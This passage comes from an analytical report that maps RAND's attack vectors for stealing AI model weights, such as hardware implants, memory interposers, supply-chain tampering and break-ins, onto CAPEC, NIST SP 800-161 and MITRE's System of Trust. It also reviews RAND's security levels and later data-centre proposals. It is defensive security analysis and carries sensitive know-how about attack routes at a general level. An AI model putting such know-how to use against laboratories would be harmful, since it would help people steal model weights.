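| Extra chip on a motherboard | Modified hardware, in SP 800-161's list of threats | Inspection on arrival (SR-10) | Perhaps, with a clean board for comparison |
| Device between a memory module and its slot | Sensors on a motherboard, in CAPEC's hardware category | Also SR-10, since CAPEC's entry has no countermeasures | Probably, if staff take out the modules |
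| Replaced cells inside a chip | Tampered chips (RF-96), in the System of Trust | X-rays, from its chapter on counterfeits | No |

For boards, the frameworks recommend the right kind of check but give little guidance on how to do it. There seems to be no public experiment on motherboards like the one Puschner and colleagues ran on chips, so nobody can say how often a trained inspector with a reference photograph would notice a chip the size of a grain of rice. A laboratory could test this by having one employee add harmless parts to a few spare boards and another look for them.

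A little extra advice would help most with memory. CAPEC's single sentence about sensors that read data on a motherboard describes the 2025 attacks rather well, although MITRE wrote it before anyone had published them. But CAPEC does not recommend looking under the memory modules, which takes a few minutes per server and no special equipment. The inspection has to happen again after repairs, because a technician can fit an interposer long after delivery. The electronic check in NIST's prototype would be a poor substitute, because a genuine module with an interposer underneath would presumably still match the factory's list.

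No check on delivery is likely to find replaced cells inside a chip. The System of Trust's X-ray tests look for defects such as broken wires, which are much larger. X-rays can show finer detail without destroying the chip, but Dorschel and colleagues note that this has so far required a particle accelerator. The laboratory's best option is to ask the chip's designer whether it compares finished chips with its own files and whether it avoids cells that look alike. These two questions would also be good first measures for RF-96.

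## RAND's physical and supply-chain attack vectors checked against the four frameworks

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024) starts from the question of which attackers a laboratory can stop, such as criminals or intelligence services. A laboratory could follow all four frameworks and still not know the answer. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, and estimates how likely each of five classes of attacker is to succeed with each vector. It also describes five levels of security to match the five classes.

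RAND (2024) drew on published sources and on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to the study's conclusion), including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six national-security officials. RAND included an attack if it had evidence that somebody had carried it out. Without such evidence, it included a new kind of attack if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or a secret one if several experts vouched for it.

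RAND took some of its structure from ATT&CK and treats its vectors as part of a wider kill chain. It does not name CAPEC, SP 800-161 or the System of Trust among the frameworks it drew on. Agreement between RAND and CAPEC is therefore better evidence than agreement between CAPEC and Miller's catalogue, which borrow from each other. RAND and CAPEC are still not fully independent, because MITRE influenced RAND through ATT&CK.

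### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND defines its classes by the resources behind a single operation and labels them OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity".

| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
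| OC4 | Intelligence agency on a routine operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. The fit is awkward because insiders have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND believes the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

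Each vector has a score from 1 to 5 for each class. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if other steps remain. RAND assumes the target is an average technology company with only basic security. The scores also take into account whether the attacker would be willing to take the risk.

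The scores apply to one attempt. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, each with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

RAND describes attacks with a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but such an attack can have up to a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt. At 20%, five attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success. At 5%, they have a 23% chance. A laboratory that expects repeated attempts should not dismiss an attack just because its score is 1.

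The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker classes, so an SL3 system should stop most OC3 attackers. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND generally puts a measure in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack in question. For example, armed break-ins score 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so SL4 requires guards and electronic systems to prevent one person, or two people together, from reaching the weights without further approval.

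### Ten vectors, with examples and scores

RAND sorts its 38 vectors into nine categories. "Unauthorized physical access to systems" has seven vectors and "supply chain attacks" has three.

| Vector | One of RAND's examples | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Fake cleaners put devices that record keystrokes on a London bank's computers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
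| Malicious placement of portable devices | A USB device from a car park infected the US Defense Department in 2008 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical access to devices in other locations | Someone reportedly copied a US commerce secretary's laptop during a trip to China | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evasion of physical access control systems | Researchers made copies of hotel master keys by exploiting a flaw in electronic locks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
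| Penetration of physical hardware security | An attacker freezes memory chips to recover encryption keys | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | Robbers incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | Soldiers broke into data centres during Myanmar's 2021 coup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned a Swiss maker of cipher machines | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
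| Code and infrastructure built into its software | Someone slipped a backdoor into a common Linux tool, discovered in 2024 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | Hackers entered the US government's personnel agency with a subcontractor's credential | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

At OC3 and above, no physical vector scores higher than tampering with equipment or code. If the scores are right, a laboratory should worry about tampering with what it buys at least as much as about break-ins.

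RAND counts eight of its 38 attack vectors as out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, although by its own scores there are nine. Four of the nine are physical: evading access controls, penetrating hardware security, armed break-ins and military takeovers. A company used to defending itself against criminals may never have planned for these attacks.

RAND gives OC3 the lowest score for armed break-ins, which is questionable. The Chicago robbers took server equipment worth thousands of dollars in the building's fourth break-in in two years, and this looks like ordinary crime. The violent thefts of AI servers from lorries in 2026 also suggest that criminals are capable of such attacks. In the score's defence, these robbers probably wanted hardware to sell, and getting usable weights from a stolen server is harder. Its accelerators lose the contents of their memory when they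 lose power, and its drives may be encrypted.

RAND puts some hardware attacks in other categories. Tampering with GPUs, for example, also appears under "AI-specific attack vectors", with the same scores as tampering with equipment in general. A reader who checked only the supply-chain category could miss RAND's warning that security in the AI supply chain is lax.

### Matching the vectors to the frameworks

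RAND does not match its vectors to CAPEC, SP 800-161 or the System of Trust, so the matches below are this report's judgements. A match is "full" if the framework has an entry that describes the attack or a measure clearly aimed at it. It is "partial" if the entry covers only part of the attack, covers it only in general terms, or covers it only at a supplier. For the System of Trust, "none" means no category covers the attack, although one of its 1,363 measures might touch on it.

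| RAND's vector | CAPEC | SP 800-161 | System of Trust | Kill chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access | Full: bypassing physical security (CAPEC-390) | Full: physical access control (PE-3) | Partial: access to suppliers' facilities | None |
| Portable devices | Full: USB memory attacks (CAPEC-457) | Full: unauthorised hardware (CM-7) | None | Full: delivery by USB drive |
| Devices in other locations | Partial: physical theft (CAPEC-507) | Partial: alternate work sites (PE-17) | None | None |
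| Evasion of access controls | Full: bypassing electronic locks (CAPEC-395) | Partial: physical access control (PE-3) | Partial: product hygiene | Partial: exploitation |
| Penetration of hardware security | Full: hardware fault injection (CAPEC-624) | Partial: tamper resistance (SR-9) | Partial: tamper resistance, under hygiene | None |
| Armed break-in | Partial: bypassing physical security (CAPEC-390) | Partial: physical access control (PE-3) | None | None |
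| Military takeover | None | Partial: facility location (PE-23) | None | None |
| Services and equipment | Full: manipulation during distribution (CAPEC-439) | Full: supply chain controls (SR family) | Full: malicious taint and counterfeits | Partial: command and control |
| Code and infrastructure | Full: malicious third-party components (CAPEC-446) | Full: provenance (SR-4) | Full: malicious taint | Partial: installation |
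| Vendors with access | Partial: use of known credentials (CAPEC-560) | Full: supplier assessments (SR-6) | Full: organisational security | Partial: the whole chain, in the vendor's network |
| **Full / partial / none** | **6 / 3 / 1** | **5 / 5 / 0** | **3 / 3 / 4** | **1 / 4 / 5** |

Of the 40 comparisons, 15 are full matches, 15 are partial and 10 are blank. A full match shows only that the framework recognises the attack. For instance, the System of Trust has a full match for equipment, although its questions cover shipping thinly and it was rated only "fair" at naming interdiction.

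CAPEC has the most full matches, as expected of a catalogue of attacks. SP 800-161 covers every vector at least partly, but NIST wrote it for managing suppliers, so it has less on attackers who drill into a chip or storm a building. The kill chain fully matches only the USB drive vector, which intruders had been seen using.

Devices in other locations, armed break-ins and military takeovers have no full match in any of the four frameworks. The gap for devices matters most in practice, because RAND gives an intelligence agency a 60–80% chance of success with that vector. CAPEC's pattern for physical theft covers a stolen laptop, but not an attacker who copies the laptop's data in a hotel room and leaves the owner with nothing missing. The laptop should not hold any weights, but it may hold a password that helps the attacker reach them.

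### Matches that a reader could dispute

**Vendors with access, in CAPEC.** CAPEC partly matches this vector, though a stricter reader could rate the match "none". MITRE's *Supply Chain* category seems relevant because its summary mentions attackers who manipulate services for the "theft of critical data", but a category is only a heading, and CAPEC's patterns about suppliers mostly concern adding something harmful to a product. *Supply Chain Attack Patterns*, a similar Defense Department catalogue by Reed, Miller and Popick, also concentrates on malicious insertion. In the personnel agency's case, the intruders took a credential from a subcontractor and logged in with it. CAPEC's pattern on known credentials covers the login but not the weak supplier.

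The questions about direct physical access in MITRE's System of Trust concern who can enter a supplier's premises. They match RAND's attack vector almost fully when a laboratory rents servers, because the model weights are then in the supplier's building. They are of little use to a laboratory that owns its data centre, since the supplier's factory holds no weights.

The System of Trust's partial match for access controls also depends on treating a lock as a product. RAND describes how a flaw in Onity's hotel locks let an attacker into dozens of rooms, and how the company refused for months to pay for replacement circuit boards. A laboratory could avoid such a company by asking how a supplier handles flaws, but the answers would not help it detect someone tampering with its own doors.

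CAPEC covers the break-in part of an armed break-in, but not violence such as overpowering a guard. MITRE acknowledges that layers of locks and alarms are "less effective at stopping deliberate and carefully planned break-ins", but its more detailed patterns concern stealth. For example, MITRE's *Domains of Attack* includes lock picking and explains that it leaves the lock undamaged if done properly.

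If any of these matches changed by one step, CAPEC and SP 800-161 would still cover most of RAND's vectors, and the kill chain would still omit most of the physical ones.

### Tampered equipment across the five classes

RAND's main advantage over the frameworks is that it ties each defence to a class of attacker. For example, its advice on the services and equipment vector, which includes tampered servers, changes from one class to the next.

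An amateur (OC1) has at most a 20% chance of success. At SL1, the laboratory checks the reputation of important software before using it and buys modern devices with a root of trust. These are ordinary precautions, and most companies get some of them by using a large cloud provider.

A professional working alone (OC2) has a 20–40% chance of succeeding, so at SL2 the security team reviews every new supplier and tracks every device on the network.

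The chance rises to 60–80% for a crime syndicate (OC3). At SL3, the laboratory buys all work devices, including servers, from suppliers it has reviewed, and avoids companies accused of espionage. Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the laboratory. Staff also search the premises regularly for unauthorised devices, perhaps once a month.

An intelligence agency on a routine operation (OC4) has a better than 80% chance of success. At SL4, the laboratory has experts audit the source code of all its hardware and automatically verifies devices before they join the network. RAND considers network cards and GPUs, which handle the weights, a particularly large gap here.

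SL4 also includes a hardware limit on outgoing data, and RAND suggests a yearly total of about 5% of the weights' size. For one terabyte of weights, that is 50 GB a year, or an average of about 13,000 bits per second. A thief would need 20 years to send out a full copy at that rate. The limit would not stop the implant from sending out an encryption key, so the laboratory still has to find the implant.

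A leading state's top-priority operation (OC5) also scores 5, the maximum. At SL5, the laboratory uses only hardware that it develops itself or that a highly trusted source recommends, such as a list from national-security agencies. Staff inspect every device in the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, hidden devices and replaced cables. The inspection might well find an interposer under a memory module if staff opened the servers.

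A laboratory could use this progression to decide which security measures to put off. If it wants to stop criminals but accepts that a determined state would get in, it can pay for supplier reviews now and leave source-code audits for later. SP 800-161 gives the same instruction to inspect critical components whoever the attacker is, so the laboratory has to work out how thorough to be.

However, RAND publishes scores only for a company at SL1, so they don't show how far careful purchasing at SL3 or SL4 would reduce an intelligence agency's 80% chance. The claim that SL4 would stop most OC4 operations is a judgement about the whole set of measures.

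Confidential computing, an SL4 measure that means running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), also needs more care than it did in 2024. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important. RAND added the condition that the TEE must resist physical attacks, and noted that GPU TEEs did not. The memory attacks of 2025 showed that widely used server processors fail this condition too, so a laboratory does not meet the measure just by using processors that have a TEE.

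### How far to trust the scores

RAND based the scores on estimates from experts, not on counts of attacks. It showed the experts the provisional results and held workshops where they could argue about them. RAND calls the published figures a "center of mass" of opinion. They are not exact averages, because some experts gave only ranges or comments.

This method is weakest for physical and supply-chain attacks, on which expert opinions varied widely, while opinions on ordinary hacking varied little. Experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Most commented on only a minority of the 38 vectors, and RAND doesn't publish how many contributed to each score. The score of 5 for an intelligence agency tampering with equipment is therefore not a measured 80%, since experts disagreed about both this type of attack and this type of attacker.

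The experts also disagreed about the defences. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some considered limits on outgoing data extremely useful, but others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

RAND argues that counting known attacks would be worse, because many of the national-security experts reported that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A score based on public cases would therefore make states look less capable than they are. This is a strong argument, since interceptions like the NSA's came to light only through a leak. But outsiders cannot check the experts' claims, and people who work in security may be inclined to overestimate threats.

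RAND did use evidence to rule out some expert opinions, disregarding any claim that an attack was impossible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out. But the public evidence for hardware attacks is thin. RAND's examples of compromised equipment include alleged Chinese tampering that gave access to the servers of leading US companies, which sounds like the disputed Super Micro story. They do not include an intercepted shipment, although the NSA documents would have provided a better-supported example.

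RAND warns that its scores may be too low. Attackers may know methods that the experts do not, and new ones are likely to appear. A state that has already built its tools can also reuse them cheaply, so estimates based on the full cost of an attack understate its likelihood.

The study mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret. RAND warns that laboratories will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for such operations domestically. This warning applies to a government that opens a crate under a warrant, but RAND does not score that case separately.

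RAND's scores are most useful for comparing attacks. A laboratory can reasonably conclude that a crime syndicate is more likely to get in through a supplier than by breaking open a security chip, because RAND scores the first attack 4 and the second 1. The laboratory has much less reason to rely on a difference between a 3 and a 4.

### What RAND leaves to the older frameworks

RAND's vector for services and equipment covers products ranging from GPUs and printers to chat software and building wiring. This breadth is a useful reminder that attackers may get in through an air-conditioning contractor, as they did at the retailer Target. But an engineer can learn little from the vector about what tampering with a particular product would involve.

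CAPEC divides supply-chain tampering into narrower attack patterns. MITRE's *Manipulation During Distribution* explains that a product may pass through several suppliers and integrators, and that someone could tamper with it during integration or packaging. CAPEC's patterns for development and production distinguish several ways of adding a bad part. For example, in CAPEC-520, an attacker with access to the assembly line or its supply of parts adds a counterfeit part.

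CAPEC-516 describes a subtler attack, in which someone swaps in an altered part while engineers are still developing the product. The engineers then adjust the rest of the design to suit that part, so the finished product contains it and behaves as the attacker wants. A buyer who compared a delivered server with the maker's reference model would find no difference, and RAND's single vector would not prompt anyone to look for this substitution.

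SP 800-161 covers the buyer's dealings with other companies better than RAND does. RAND wants suppliers to be as secure as the laboratory, but doesn't explain how to get them to agree. NIST's controls let the buyer put specific duties in the contract and have the seller pass them on to subcontractors. RAND also includes no protections for goods in transit, such as tracking crates or hiding the buyer's name, and no inspection at the loading dock. Its automatic check at SL4 runs when a device tries to join the network, and could miss an added chip.

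Disposal is another gap. RAND warns that attackers can recover data from discarded drives, but its only measure that directly addresses disposal is shredding paper. The laboratory would have to get instructions for wiping drives from elsewhere, such as NIST SP 800-171, which SL3 references. SP 800-161 also has its own controls for disposal.

The System of Trust can help with the supplier reviews that RAND recommends from SL2 onwards. RAND suggests choosing reputable and independent companies, but a purchasing department needs to know what to ask them. The department could start with MITRE's questions about ownership, facility access and incoming parts, although few of them concern risks specific to AI laboratories.

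RAND defends being more specific than general frameworks. It argues that letting each organisation set its own requirements works well when that organisation bears the losses, but less well when a theft could harm the public. An organisation could follow a flexible framework faithfully and still be insecure, which is a fair criticism of SP 800-161 because it leaves blanks for the buyer to fill in. RAND concedes that a fixed list can distract an organisation from its own needs, and it doesn't offer its security levels as a certification standard.

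### Algorithmic insights and secure data centres

RAND has since extended this work twice. In its 2026 study of algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better), RAND identifies 44 attack vectors. It keeps the five classes of attacker and adds five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5. These build on the levels for weights, so a laboratory first protects its weights and then adds measures to protect its insights.

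The study's supply-chain measures become stricter from ISL3 onwards. ISL3 introduces supply-chain assurance, insider-threat programmes and network segmentation, which RAND thinks leading AI companies could probably start on immediately. ISL4 and ISL5 involve "supply chain compartmentalizing", which presumably means limiting what any one supplier can learn or reach. Both levels also require isolated facilities with shielding against the signals that equipment gives off.

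RAND advises laboratories that may eventually need ISL4 or ISL5 to plan supply-chain verification now, because it can take years. This seems wise for AI hardware, since a laboratory has little chance of changing how a server is made after ordering it.

Better hardware would not solve the main problem the study describes. Insights are small enough to leak in a conversation, so an employee could reveal them at a conference however thoroughly the laboratory inspected its servers. The study's participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

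RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, is more directly about hardware. It proposes buildings for running trained models at SL5, which is meant to protect against the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. For the most important components, RAND recommends using formal methods to prove mathematically that their designs meet their specifications. Keeping these components simple, with only the features they need, makes such proofs more practical.

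These measures would make a hidden implant less useful. An implant could not simply contact its owner if the only link to its part of the building carried data inward. But users still need to receive the model's answers, so some data has to leave. A formal proof that a chip's design is correct also does not show that the foundry followed the design, so a laboratory would still need to check the finished chips.

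The proposal is a marked change from 2024, when RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND now says that such centres can be built with proven technologies. The two positions are partly compatible, because the earlier study was about protecting models that served customers over the internet, whereas the new centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses.

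RAND next recommends beginning detailed design and prototyping. Until somebody builds one of these centres and a skilled team attacks it, the case that it could resist an OC5 operation will still depend on the design and expert judgement.
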